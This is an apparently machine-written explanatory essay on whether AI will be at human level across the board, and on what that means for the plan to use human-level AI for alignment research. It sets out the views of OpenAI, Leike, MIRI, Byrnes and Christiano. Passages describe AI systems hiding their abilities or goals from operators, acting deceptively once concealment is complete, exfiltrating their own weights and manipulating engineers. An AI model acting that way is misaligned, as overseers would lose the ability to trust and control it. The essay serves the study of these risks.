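# Whether AI will ever be at human level across the board

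## The argument and the plan it is aimed at

AI alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers intend. It is hardest for superintelligence, which is AI that substantially surpasses the best humans in all cognitive work that matters, because people could no longer judge for themselves whether such a system was behaving as they wished. One common proposal, called bootstrapping, is to build AI of about human ability, check its behaviour by methods people can still follow, and then have it work on aligning a stronger system.

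Some people who expect advanced AI to be catastrophic answer that there will be no roughly human-level AI to use. They think AI passes through the human range of skill quickly, and at a different time in each domain. A system still too weak for one part of a researcher's job would then already be far better than people at another part.

### The automated alignment researcher

The best-known version of the plan came from OpenAI. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a new team led by Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. The team had four years to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence, and OpenAI promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. OpenAI conceded that existing methods would not be enough. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's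 ratings of its answers, works only as far as people can supervise the model, and OpenAI did not expect people to reliably supervise AI much smarter than themselves. The team therefore planned to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", run it on vast amounts of computing power, and align superintelligence step by step.

According to the announcement, the human team had to do three things to make that first researcher trustworthy. First, it had to develop a training method for tasks that people find hard to evaluate, which meant using AI systems to help assess other AI systems and studying how a model applies what it learned under supervision to tasks that nobody supervises. Second, it had to validate the result by automatically searching for bad behaviour and for worrying patterns inside the model. Third, it had to deliberately train some misaligned models to test whether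 its methods caught them.

A few weeks later, in a podcast interview with Filan (2023), *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, Leike explained what "human-level" meant. He said that AI systems have different strengths from people, and that the language models of 2023 were vastly better than humans at translation and knowing facts but worse at arithmetic. The team would therefore hand over one type of task after another, rather than replace one employee at a time, while people concentrated on whatever was left. He wanted AI to do 99 or 99.9 percent of the tasks, because the tasks left to people limit the pace. If people do one task in a hundred, and the tasks are of similar size, the same staff can support about a hundred times as much research.

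Some of those tasks are ordinary machine-learning engineering, such as writing and running experiments. Others are specific to alignment, such as deciding which experiments would improve the supervision of AI. Leike noted that experts disagree even about the most promising directions for this work. He expected the wider field to automate the engineering anyway and saw the rest as his team's task. The automated researcher would start by working out how to align its own next version, rather than a superintelligence. That version would have more brainpower for aligning the one after it.

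The team lasted less than a year. In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike left within days of each other, and OpenAI disbanded the team and reassigned its remaining members, about 25 people. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, that it never received anything close to the promised share and that managers routinely refused its requests for extra capacity. One said nobody had ever told the team how to calculate the 20 percent. These people spoke anonymously and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn, but Leike said in public that his team had struggled for computing power. The team did publish one set of experiments, in December 2023, on getting a weaker model to control a stronger one. The team's breakup is evidence about OpenAI's priorities but hardly any about bootstrapping, since it happened before anyone had an automated researcher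 to try.

Leike moved to Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and in January 2026, after the team had ended, he restated its aim in *Alignment is not solved*. He wrote that it is enough to build a model that is as good as human researchers at alignment research, and aligned well enough that they trust it to do this research more than they trust themselves. Nobody would then have to align superintelligence directly. He thought such a model was in sight. He said Claude already wrote almost all of the research code and did most of the transcript reading, but that "research taste", the judgement of what is worth trying, might be hard to automate.

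Anthropic has since tested whether language models could help to align themselves, in *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026). Nine instances of Claude outperformed human researchers on an open alignment problem. However, The Decoder reported that the winning method brought no statistically significant improvement on Anthropic's production model, and that Anthropic considered the problem unusually well suited to automation.

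A second experiment, from August, came closer to the plan. Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 try to correct an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model that had not yet gone through most of its alignment training. Within 60 hours, Sonnet 5 had tried more than 50 solutions. The best closed 65 percent of the gap to a perfect score on the alignment tests, compared with 72 percent for the version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. A weaker model thus did useful alignment work on a stronger one, which bootstrapping requires at every step. But Anthropic acknowledges that the tests are only proxies for misbehaviour in the real world, and it did not check whether the gains survive extensive further training on other tasks.

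OpenAI puts an automated AI researcher first among its three main goals, and its *Research acceleration* (2026) repeated in September that the company aims to build one safely. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*, the company already has a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days, and it hopes to have the full researcher by March 2028. Such a system could speed up work that makes models more capable as readily as work that makes them safer. Kahn's *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a warning about the dangers of this acceleration at the same time and called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily.

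### Three claims about human level

*The Problem*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), contains the elements of the opposing argument. MIRI has studied alignment for two decades and now wants governments to halt progress toward superintelligence. It cites protein structure prediction and board games such as Go as fields in which AI spent little or no time at the level of top human professionals, and it advises readers to stop thinking in terms of "human-level" AI. It expects weak AIs to mix subhuman and superhuman skills, and strong AIs to fall well outside the human range.

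MIRI also says that using unaligned AIs to align superintelligence is unsound because it is hazardous to entrust work as complex as alignment research to an unaligned system. This objection is separate from the argument about human level, so refuting that argument would not answer MIRI's whole case against the plan.

The human range on a task is the span of performance from a stated low human level, such as a beginner or the weakest professional, up to the best human. The entry date is when the best AI reaches the bottom of that range, the exit date is when the best AI passes the top, and the crossing time is the time between them. The choice of low level matters a good deal, because AI takes longer to get from beginner to champion than from weakest professional to champion. AI is at human level across the board for a given job when it is simultaneously within the human range on every skill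 the job needs.

People often run three claims together here:

- Each crossing is fast. On any one task, AI goes from the bottom of the human range to the top in a short time.
- Crossings happen at different times. AI may have left the human range on one task before it enters the range on another.
- No period of overall human level exists.

Fast progress alone does not show that there will be no period when AI is at human level overall. If AI crossed the human range on every research skill during the same three months, that period would last three months, though this might be too short to be useful.

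AI may never be at human level in every skill at once, because it may pass through the human range in some skills before it reaches that range in others. This is easy to miss if one imagines a single scale of intelligence, as *Four Phases of AGI*, an essay for policymakers, does. The essay places human-level AI in a band between below-human and superhuman AI. The band has blurred edges and an unknown width, perhaps as narrow as the band of visible light in the electromagnetic spectrum. An AI climbing a single scale would have to pass through this band, and people could disagree only about how long that would take. But the essay adds that abilities may advance at different rates, so a system in one band may have some skills that look much better or worse than the band would suggest.

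### Entry and exit dates

AI is at human level across the board only between the latest entry date and the earliest exit date among the skills the job needs. The length of the period is the earliest exit date minus the latest entry date, and if the result is zero or negative there is no period. Take an invented job that needs three skills:

| Skill | Entry date | Exit date | Crossing time |
|---|---|---|---|
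| A | 2020 | 2024 | 4 years |
| B | 2022 | 2026 | 4 years |
| C | 2025 | 2029 | 4 years |

The latest entry is C's, in 2025, and the earliest exit is A's, in 2024. By the time AI can do C as well as a weak human, it has been better than every human at A for a year. AI is therefore never at human level in every skill at once, although it took four years to go from entry to exit in each. If C's entry were in 2023 and the other dates stayed the same, AI would be at human level overall for one year, from 2023 to 2024.

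When every skill takes equally long to cross, the length of the period is the crossing time minus the spread between the first entry date and the last. In the table, that is four years minus five, so there is no such period. If the whole crossing of C came two years earlier, it would be four minus three, and the period would last one year. Uneven entry dates can therefore rule out the period even if no crossing is fast. Showing that AI took years, or even decades, to cross the human range in some field does not refute a critic of bootstrapping unless the crossings also took longer than the gaps between their entry dates.

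The formula also implies that the period can never be longer than the shortest crossing time, so if AI crosses one skill in six months, the period for the whole job is at most six months. Adding a skill to the list can shorten the period but never lengthen it. Pocket calculators beat the best humans at arithmetic decades ago. If arithmetic is one of a researcher's skills, and a calculator counts as AI, the last chance for a machine to be at human level across the board in research passed long ago. Nobody thinks this rules out useful and safe research assistants, which suggests that the strict definition leaves out something important.

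The argument leaves out that an AI can be useful, and safe enough to use, while some of its skills are outside the human range. In 2025 the AI in the table can do A, B and C. It is better than anyone at A, which is no drawback for getting the work done. Whether it is a danger depends on what A is. Filan asked Leike in 2023 whether superhuman skills would be a problem for the plan, and Leike replied that the question was how risky it is to run the system on alignment research. Knowing many facts is not frightening, but being able to lie coherently is, and so is being able to break through security to copy the model's own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to another computer, or to persuade an engineer to do it. Leike proposed measuring those abilities directly and comparing them with how much the system helps.

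On that test, the period can start earlier and end later. AI can become useful before the latest entry date, because people can do the tasks that it cannot. It can remain usable after the earliest exit date, until some dangerous skill outgrows the safeguards. In its August report, Anthropic says it might want Claude to align its stronger successors directly once Claude is better at alignment research than the best human researchers, which would put the handover beyond the human range.

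Exit dates still matter for supervision. In 2026, Leike argued that people can trust a human-level automated researcher because they will be able to read and understand what it does, since alignment research is their own field. He also says that many current methods will no longer work in the same way once models act in ways people do not understand. If AI surpasses everyone at judging research directions while it is still poor at some other part of the work, people lose this check before AI can do the whole job. The loss is smaller where people can verify a result they could not have produced, such as a formal proof.

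A more direct objection, which does not depend on the human range, is that the skills that make an AI researcher useful may also make it dangerous. Filan suggested to Leike that an automated alignment researcher has to be creative, plan toward a goal and think very well about how AI goes wrong, and that this combination sounds dangerous in itself. *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce*, a commentary on the 2023 announcement, likewise called a human-level AI researcher dangerous-sounding, even if it cannot do every human task.

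Leike answered that the order in which models gain skills as they grow is an empirical question, and that a system doing small, well-defined tasks doesn't need long-term goals. Filan doubted that this fits with automating 99.9 percent of the research, since working out what an aligned AI requires is a large part of the difficulty. Leike thought developers could join small tasks together and supply the wider purpose in the instructions, though this would be less efficient. He could accept the inefficiency because an automated alignment researcher, unlike a commercial chatbot, doesn't have to compete in a market.

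Neither of them could settle this in 2023, and the entry-and-exit calculation cannot settle it either. The plan depends on whether AI becomes able to do much of alignment research before it becomes too dangerous to rely on, and whether the period between those two points is long enough to get the research done. If some AI abilities are far above human level and others are below it, that could lengthen the period or eliminate it, depending on which abilities come first.

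## The case that AI passes human level quickly and unevenly

MIRI expects weak AIs to have uneven skills and strong AIs to have superhuman ones, and it sees no reason for progress to slow at human level. It does not rule out a stage in between, when AI is about as good as the best human scientists and engineers, but it thinks this stage is unlikely to last long.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, and Nate Soares, its president, made the wider case in their September 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to a review in Lawfare, they avoid the popular term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), which loosely means AI with a wide range of human-level abilities, because people disagree so much about it.

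In *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, a page of their book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares say that a very fast takeoff, from AI of about human ability to superintelligence, is fairly likely. But they say their argument only requires AI to keep improving until it surpasses people, at whatever speed. Speed matters to them mainly because it determines how early people have to react. It matters more to anyone who hopes to use human-level AI for alignment research, because that research takes time.

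### The village idiot and Einstein

Yudkowsky's best-known argument for a quick crossing is that the human range is narrow. People tend to picture intelligence as a scale on which a mouse, a chimpanzee, a village idiot and Einstein are about equally far apart. Yudkowsky puts the village idiot and Einstein at almost the same point, with the animals far below them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom took up the comparison in *Superintelligence* (2014). The blogger Scott Alexander (2017), in *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, explained the reasoning, which has two premises:

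- Human brains differ very little from one another compared with how much they differ from animal brains, whether one counts neurons, compares structures or asks how much evolution it took to produce the difference.
- AI moves up this scale without slowing down sharply when it gets to people.

If both are true, AI should get from an ordinary person's level to Einstein's in a small fraction of the time it took to get from a mouse's to a chimpanzee's. In Alexander's example, AI reaches a mouse's level in 2020 and a chimpanzee's in 2030. For all anyone knows, it could then reach an ordinary person's level on 1 January 2040 and Einstein's the next day.

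The history of AI does not fit this well. Katja Grace, who has collected measurements of AI progress in many fields, found that chess programs took about fifty years to go from beating the worst human players to beating the best. She suggests that people's abilities vary because harmful mutations keep arising and natural selection removes them only gradually. Breaking a random part can make a machine much worse, but that doesn't mean the machine was easy to design or that adding a random part would improve it. So two brains can look nearly identical even though getting from the performance of one to that of the other would take a lot of engineering.

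Alexander also considers whether the human range might be wide. He imagines a scale on which a mouse scores 10, a chimpanzee 20, a village idiot 50, an ordinary person 100 and Einstein 200. An AI project that took five years to reach the chimpanzee's level could then need about fifty more to pass Einstein at a constant pace. Measurements of animals don't settle how wide the range is. The encephalization quotient, which compares brain size with body size, is about 0.5 for mice, 2.5 for chimpanzees and 7.5 for humans. The step from mouse to chimpanzee is larger than the step from chimpanzee to human as a ratio (five times against three) but smaller as a difference (two units against five). The first premise therefore depends on the choice of scale, and no one has shown which scale AI progress follows.

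Even if both premises are granted, the argument supports only the claim that AI will pass human level quickly, since an AI improving along a single scale would still pass through human level. The claim that it will do so unevenly requires measuring different skills separately, as Alexander does in another of his explanations. He thought the self-driving cars of the time already had better reflexes than people and never got lost, but coped much worse with ice or with animals running into the road. Such a car falls within the human range on average, but its mix of strengths and weaknesses is unlike a human driver's. He found it surprising, though, that very high and very low skills would so often average out to within the human range.

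### From chimpanzee to human

Alexander saw that a wide range of human intelligence would not be entirely reassuring. If evolution made humans so much more intelligent than chimpanzees in so short a time, intelligence may be easy to increase once the basic design exists. Yudkowsky relies heavily on this comparison.

Human and chimpanzee brains have the same main parts. Yudkowsky and Soares write in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that humans have no special "engineering" module to explain why they can go to the Moon and chimpanzees cannot. The human prefrontal cortex is more developed and some of the wiring differs, but the main anatomical difference is that human brains are three or four times larger, a size they reached in small steps.

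Yudkowsky argued from human evolution to AI in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), which contains his commentary on an essay about takeoff by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, followed by a conversation between the two. Natural selection adds a few genes at a time, and it favoured early humans who were good at chipping handaxes and outwitting each other. It didn't select them for nuclear physics, chemistry or metallurgy, yet much the same brains later mastered all of these and built nuclear power plants. Yudkowsky concluded that some fairly small change to a chimpanzee-like design must open up a great many fields together, and that AI developers might come across a similar change. He estimated that chimpanzees have at least 95 percent of the human "brain tech" but less than 10 percent of the human effect on the environment.

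Christiano objects that evolution did not select for usefulness. Whatever a process selects for tends to improve gradually, while everything else can change abruptly. Chimpanzees are nearly useless at human work because evolution never selected them for it. AI developers do select for usefulness, so Christiano expects it to rise more steadily in AI than it did in primates. He thinks this explains the leap from chimpanzees to humans more simply than the idea that intelligence is unlike every other technology.

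Yudkowsky agrees that the path to general intelligence should look at least somewhat different from evolution's when people aim for generality, and that gradient descent, the method of small repeated adjustments that trains neural networks, has opened another route into some fields. But he objects that Christiano points to a difference between evolution and engineering and then assumes it makes progress smooth. He thinks the one known case of general intelligence shows that small changes in design can have very large effects, and that Christiano has no comparable evidence for a gradual path.

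The comparison shows that such a design exists, since people have it, but not when AI will reach one or how much useful AI developers will build first. Yudkowsky and Soares admit they don't know which change mattered in humans. It may have been communication, abstract thought, or several abilities that all had to be good enough at once. They also note that AIs, unlike early humans, have had some knowledge of language and science from the start, so language and science may not produce a sudden advance a second time.

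Size alone does not seem to explain why the enlargement of the brain had such a large effect in human evolution. Yudkowsky and Soares note that GPT-2 had about 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model, and that an unofficial estimate gives GPT-4 about 1.8 trillion. They use these figures to show how fast AI can grow by a factor of three or four. But language models grew by that much at least five times in the four years between GPT-2 and GPT-4, and although they improved a great deal, none of these enlargements had a comparable effect.

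### General ability that shows little until there is enough of it

Yudkowsky responds to the lack of a sudden advance so far by saying that we should not expect much warning of one. In his model, an AI can have a fair amount of general ability, which he has called "G", and still look unimpressive. The practical results come once it has accumulated enough.

The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* uses nuclear fission to explain how AI could pass human level quickly. Each neutron in a lump of uranium releases some average number of new neutrons. The reaction dies out if that number is slightly below one and runs away if it is slightly above. Adding uranium raises the number smoothly past one, without changing what happens inside the atoms. A steady rise in what researchers measure could likewise end in an abrupt change in what AI can do. METR, which tracks the length of tasks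 AI can complete, has found a roughly exponential trend, but Yudkowsky and Soares do not take it as a sign that the effects will be gradual.

Yudkowsky distinguishes deep generality from a shallow kind (Yudkowsky and Christiano). He thinks GPT-3, a language model from 2020, and MuZero, a game-playing system from Google DeepMind, were less intelligent and less deeply general than a chimpanzee. GPT-3 was still better than chimpanzees at a wide variety of text problems, and MuZero at a wide variety of Atari games, because gradient descent can memorise a huge number of shallow patterns. This would explain why weak AIs have odd mixtures of skills. Their performance depends on which patterns they have learned, whereas an AI with enough deep generality could work out what it needs in almost any field.

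The two parts of MIRI's forecast therefore depend on different mechanisms. Shallow learning produces uneven skills, and a general core then raises them all. If the core arrives late and works fast, AI goes from below people at something important to above them at nearly everything. But AI could do most of a researcher's work without ever acquiring the core if shallow learning spreads far enough to cover it.

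Quintin Pope (2023), in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, replied that progress toward general AI had been fast but smooth. Language models had improved steadily in the almost three years since GPT-3. He expected future advances to follow the same pattern and to leave existing alignment methods mostly working. Yudkowsky can correctly say that smooth progress is what one would see below a threshold. But this makes the threshold model hard to test, because a sudden advance would count in its favour while years of gradual improvement would hardly count against it.

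AI that has large practical effects while still below the threshold would count against this view. Yudkowsky said in 2021 that GPT-3 was not transforming society because it wasn't good enough, and he doubted that better systems could transform the economy before superintelligence, partly because regulation would hold them back. Large effects should therefore come more easily in AI research, which has few regulators, than in the wider economy. Leike reported in January 2026 that Claude wrote almost all of his research code, which is a large effect on AI research from a system still short of superintelligence. This is some evidence that shallow skills, or whatever language models have, can achieve more than the chimpanzee comparison would suggest.

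### Why progress would not stop at human level

MIRI argues that computers have advantages that would carry AI past human level, whatever produces general ability. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire, although computers use far more energy for the same work. A computer can have much more working memory and storage than a brain. Evolution could not make human heads much larger without hindering childbirth or upright walking, but a developer can sometimes give an AI ten times the computing power by connecting ten times as many chips. Developers can also copy or redesign software quickly. An AI that is good at improving AI could improve itself, then use its greater ability to improve itself further, a process the mathematician I. J. Good called an intelligence explosion.

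MIRI adds that human brains are far from the best possible design for science. People are poor at mental arithmetic, for instance, and evolution never selected for it. This makes it hard to believe that the ability of the best human scientists is a natural limit. But even without a limit at human level, AI could pass that level slowly.

A more specific objection is that AI may already have used up these advantages by the time it reaches human level. Steven Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, attributes this kind of argument to Christiano before trying to answer it. If an AI matches a human researcher only because it runs much faster and can make hundreds of attempts where the researcher makes one, then its speed and extra attempts are already compensating for poor judgement, and they won't produce another leap once it reaches human level. MIRI's own observation that current systems write prose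 and code orders of magnitude faster than any person fits this picture, because people still have to direct those systems.

Byrnes replies that the objection can't apply to every advantage. If speed, scale and copying are all easy to add, something else must be holding AI back. That obstacle must be slow to fix, and it must let AI do impressive things but keep it from superintelligence even after hundreds of person-years of experiments. He can't think of such an obstacle for the kind of AI he expects. Language models have at least some possible obstacles of this kind, such as the weak long-term memory and lack of continuous learning that Yudkowsky and Soares mention, though they add that fixing these could cause a sudden advance.

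Hardware may limit how far AI can improve itself. In the discussion under *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom 2*, one participant expected better software alone to improve AI between tenfold and a thousandfold before further gains needed slow and expensive hardware changes. He worried about a hundredfold improvement over six to twelve months, in contrast to stories in which AI improves more than ten-thousandfold within days. Another participant thought that arguments from efficiency and smooth progress prove too much, because they would also have ruled out humans surpassing other animals. Even the slower scenario takes no more than a year, so rejecting the most extreme intelligence explosion does little to help the case for bootstrapping.

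### Byrnes and the next kind of AI

Byrnes expects a fast takeoff for a different reason. He thinks a new kind of AI that works more like the human brain will become superintelligent, and that it will need remarkably little further work to get there once it starts to look promising. He doesn't think language models will ever become superintelligent.

Byrnes's evidence is the human cortex, the outer layer of the brain. He describes it as a more or less uniform learning system with about 100 million repeating units, whose basic design has to fit into a fairly small genome. Billions of human brains share this design, and with it people have learned farming, science and how to run companies. Byrnes infers that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that nobody has yet discovered. He thinks language models lack it and compensate with enormous amounts of computing power and engineering.

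Byrnes expects the change to be fast because of how a brain-like AI would learn. Language models get most of their power from imitating human text, which makes them useful early but, he thinks, also limits them to roughly what people already know. A brain-like AI would have to work things out for itself. It would look unimpressive for a long time, since most of the difficulty lies in getting it to understand language and do intellectual work at all. Once it could do both, few obstacles to superintelligence would remain. He compares it to AlphaZero, a game-playing program that learned without human examples and needed little extra work to get from skilled to far beyond human play.

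He offers numbers that he admits are guesses. Once the new AI is clearly relevant, he expects reaching superintelligence to take 0 to 30 person-years of research and zero to two calendar years. *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario based on language models, has millions of person-years of research. Training an AI from scratch to adult human level might take a couple of weeks, possibly on a single consumer graphics card. He disagrees with Yudkowsky in that his scenario does not need self-improvement. He thinks an AI that is excellent at AI research will already have the general competence that matters, so the critical step will be over.

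If he is right, almost nobody would use the new AI before it became superintelligent, because it would be less useful than language models until shortly before then, and its developers would rather spend their time improving it than selling it. The world would not have human-level AI workers for years, and perhaps not even for weeks, before superintelligence arrived.

The obvious objection is that someone would already have found such a valuable method, or would at least notice it early and invest. Byrnes concedes that such sudden breakthroughs are rare, but he cites wheels on suitcases and the original Bitcoin as inventions that could have come much sooner. He also points out that the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, has stayed open despite a million-dollar prize. In a later part of the 2021 conversations (Christiano and Yudkowsky, 2021), Christiano grants that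 a method can emerge suddenly, but he expects anything that leads to world-changing AI to have attracted far more work beforehand than language models had in 2021. He would regard it as a serious challenge to his view if a breakthrough from a neglected part of the field produced a major application, as Byrnes predicts.

In the essay, Byrnes assumes without argument that language models will fall short, and says people will probably find out quite soon. He put them in the same category as programming tools and search engines, which help researchers but do no research. Anthropic's August experiment has since weakened his premise somewhat, because Claude Sonnet 5 tested ways of correcting a stronger model, which is more than a search engine does. Language models could still fail to reach superintelligence. But if they can do research at all, they could help people work on aligning brain-like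 AI before anyone builds it, and it would then matter less how quickly that AI arrived.

### Too weak to help or too dangerous to use

Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that no AI will be both able to solve alignment and safe enough to be given the job. In *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, another page of the supplement, they argue that serious attempts to solve alignment tend to require a much better understanding of intelligence and how to build it, and that scientists have made only a little progress on this in seventy years. They think an AI that could succeed where scientists have failed would be intelligent enough to be strategic and deceptive, while a weaker one would be safer but wouldn't solve the problem.

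Yudkowsky wrote in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that he saw no way for everyone to avoid this choice by retreating to weak AI and safe, modest problems. Zvi Mowshowitz summarised the reason in *On AGI Ruin*. If one developer holds back, others can still build powerful AI, and the only known ways to stop them also require powerful AI.

Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that people could check the AI's work. They think the field has shown no ability to tell good alignment plans from bad ones, even when humans wrote all the plans, nobody was trying to deceive anyone and there were years to think. Developers who keep asking an AI for new plans until they can't find a flaw may end up with a plan too complicated for them to see the flaw in. Catching the AI in a bad plan would not give it the goal of producing a good one. They can imagine a young AI telling its developers that it will betray them one day, and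 the developers training it to stop saying so.

Byrnes reaches a similar conclusion. He expects that by the time the brain-like AI he envisions can contribute to alignment research, inventing superintelligence will be much easier for it. Superintelligence will take only a little more trial and error, he thinks, while alignment will still need difficult conceptual work.

The dilemma's weak point is that it treats alignment as one problem that a single AI either can or cannot solve. Leike's plan divides the work between people and successive versions of the AI. The August experiment is a small example, as Sonnet 5 was useful without being able to solve alignment as a whole. Yudkowsky and Soares would probably not be persuaded, because they distinguish between solving alignment and training a model until it mostly acts nicely, and they expect that kind of good behaviour to break down in a superintelligence.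 Measuring how fast AI crosses the human range will not show whether many small improvements can add up to a solution to alignment.

The dilemma also has less to do with speed than the other arguments, because it depends on whether AI can do the research before it becomes dangerous. If the danger comes first, even ten years at human level would not make the plan safe, although people would have longer to notice the danger and stop. According to Lawfare's review, one question Yudkowsky and Soares have not settled is what happens before the first superhuman AI. That includes whether AI can do the research before it becomes dangerous.

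## The case that broadly human-level AI comes years before superintelligence

Paul Christiano has argued since 2018 that AI will be extremely useful for some years before it is overwhelmingly powerful. If he is right, people could use AI for alignment research before it became too dangerous to rely on. His argument does not depend on AI matching people at every skill along the way, which he does not expect.

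### *Takeoff Speeds*

In his essay *Takeoff Speeds* (2018), Christiano wrote that the main disagreement about takeoff is over what happens before superintelligence, not after it. People who expect a fast takeoff imagine a world much like that of 2018, except that one project is about to gain a decisive advantage. Christiano expects weaker AI to have transformed the world by then. His argument runs as follows:

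1. Before anyone builds an incredibly capable AI, someone will build a slightly worse one, because a worse version of something is easier to build.
2. The slightly worse AI will have almost as large an effect. If the best AI could make the world economy grow by 100 percent a year, a merely very powerful one might make it grow by 50 percent.
3. Developers try to make AI useful, so they will build and sell general ability while it is still weak.
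4. They also invest heavily in whatever works. When many well-funded teams are trying every cheap improvement, few large and easy jumps remain for one team to find.

Christiano concludes that the gap between very powerful and incredibly powerful AI is probably years, rather than months or decades. He thinks history strongly supports the first two steps of his argument, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception. The third step is his answer to the comparison between chimpanzees and humans, which he considers the best argument against his view.

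He answers most other arguments for a fast takeoff by pointing to a weaker AI that would come first. If a powerful AI could improve itself, a weaker one could already do so more slowly. If a powerful AI would be much quicker to put to use than today's systems, a weaker one would fall somewhere in between. If someone could make a sudden advance by scaling up a trained model, someone else would have trained a smaller model first.

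This kind of reply works well against anyone who compares superintelligence with no AI at all, but it doesn't show how long the intermediate stage would last. A weaker AI might take a month to make an improvement that a stronger one makes in a week, and a month would be little use to alignment researchers.

### A four-year doubling before a one-year doubling

Christiano made his forecast testable by stating it in terms of economic growth. He predicts that world output will double over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. He also expects an eight-year doubling before a two-year one.

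Christiano calls this a slow takeoff, which can be misleading. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, compares his definition with Bostrom's, in which a slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one takes months or years, and a fast one takes minutes to days. A takeoff that is slow by Christiano's definition could therefore be moderate by Bostrom's.

*A slow takeoff might still look fast* gives a simple model in which AI is a perfect substitute for human workers and AI output triples every year. World output is therefore human output plus AI output. The table sets human output at 100 in the year AI output matches it, and assumes human output grows 3 percent a year.

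| Year | Human output | AI output | World output |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 89 | 1 | 90 |
| −3 | 92 | 4 | 95 |
| −2 | 94 | 11 | 105 |
| −1 | 97 | 33 | 130 |
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| 1 | 103 | 300 | 403 |

In this model, world output more than doubles in the four years up to year 0 and then doubles again in one year, so Christiano's prediction narrowly comes true. Two years before AI matches human output, it produces only about a tenth of the world's goods and services.

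Faster growth reverses the result. If AI output grew tenfold every year, the first one-year doubling would start when AI produced only an eighth as much as people. World output would have risen by little more than a quarter over the previous four years. The model's result depends on whether AI output grows by more or less than a factor of three a year, and Christiano's general argument does not establish the growth rate.

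Economic growth is also an indirect measure of what bootstrapping requires. AI may automate much of AI research before it automates much of the economy, so researchers could have years of useful help without a four-year doubling. Or the economy could double because AI does office work that contributes nothing to alignment.

### Yudkowsky's objection to the second step

When Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed the essay in 2021, Yudkowsky said he did not expect growth to climb through intermediate rates. In his main scenario, the economy keeps growing at about 5 percent a year until AI suddenly kills everyone.

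Yudkowsky accepts that every powerful AI will have some precursor, but he doubts that the precursor will have much effect. An hour before physicists at the University of Chicago started the first self-sustaining nuclear reaction, they had a uranium pile that could almost sustain one, but earlier nuclear experiments had produced hardly any net power. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their Flyer, but these were not aeroplanes that flew 80 percent slower. He also suggests that no earlier company with 95 percent of Jeff Bezos's ideas now has a tenth of Amazon's market value.

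These examples show that the second step is not a general law. The Amazon example is weaker than the others, though, because a company can lose nearly all its customers to a slightly better rival while still offering something useful. Alignment researchers only need the second-best AI to help them, whether or not it wins a market.

Yudkowsky's other example is deception. An AI that can hide 95 percent of the meaning of its actions has good reason to do nothing suspicious, because its operators would catch it, while one that can hide all of it has good reason to act. A small increase in ability could therefore cause a large change in behaviour that nothing in the earlier AI's behaviour would have revealed.

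Christiano replied to a version of this in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), his response to Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin*. Developers constantly train AI to do things that look impressive, which selects against systems that hold back. He argues that by the time AI can design molecular nanotechnology, earlier systems will certainly have done something only slightly less impressive. This is a good reason to expect that AI will not conceal its abilities for long. It is less reassuring about goals, because an AI could do excellent research and still hide what it wants.

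### Useful for alignment while still subhuman in places

The 2022 list bears more directly on bootstrapping than *Takeoff Speeds* does, because it is about alignment research rather than the economy. Christiano thought AI would soon be able to generate ideas, notice problems with them and propose changes. He expected it to do this in a small way well before it could double the pace of AI research, and to speed up alignment research greatly by the time it reached that point.

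Self-improvement would therefore shorten the time available for alignment work but increase how much gets done in that time. Christiano expects AI to get gradually better at improving AI, by doing research and development much as people do, rather than to reach a critical point at which it becomes "smart enough to improve itself". He acknowledges that this doesn't solve the problem, since AI may fail at alignment just as people may.

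He also expects the first transformative AI to rely heavily on being fast and cheap. Such systems could change the world well before they understood most of it better than people do, and they might still be subhuman in many important ways. He originally added that they would make human contributions to alignment obsolete at this stage, but he retracted this. Developers would train them on small tasks with quick feedback and combine their work in large projects, involving many people at first and fewer later.

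Christiano's view therefore requires AI to be broadly useful for long enough, and to lack the abilities that would make it too dangerous to use. Like Leike's plan, it does not require AI to be at human level across the board.

Persuasion is one of those abilities. Yudkowsky expects AI powerful enough to make a decisive difference to be very good at manipulating people too, which would make it hard to trust its arguments. Christiano replies that an AI with a human mix of abilities would become superhuman at research and at persuasion around the same time, and that either could come first. But developers can favour research by training AI mainly for it, giving it suitable tools and having many AIs work together. He also thinks that in almost every field, people can check research much more easily than they can produce it.

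Christiano says he mostly states his disagreements without arguing for them, and his list does not establish how large the gap will be between AI becoming useful and becoming dangerous. He also agrees with Yudkowsky that there are probably no strong technical obstacles around human level, and that AI could go from doing a tiny part of the world's intellectual work to doing most of it within a few years. He expects the time between AI having a large impact and the world becoming unrecognisable to be years rather than decades, with a real chance that it will be months.

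### The argument over "as soon as"

In August 2025, critics and defenders of MIRI's essay *The Problem* argued on the forum LessWrong about whether broadly human-level AI will come years before superintelligence. The essay claims that as soon as AI can do something at all, or very soon afterwards, it "vastly outstrips any human's ability" to do it. MIRI calls this a common pattern and says it would be very strange if science and engineering were exceptions.

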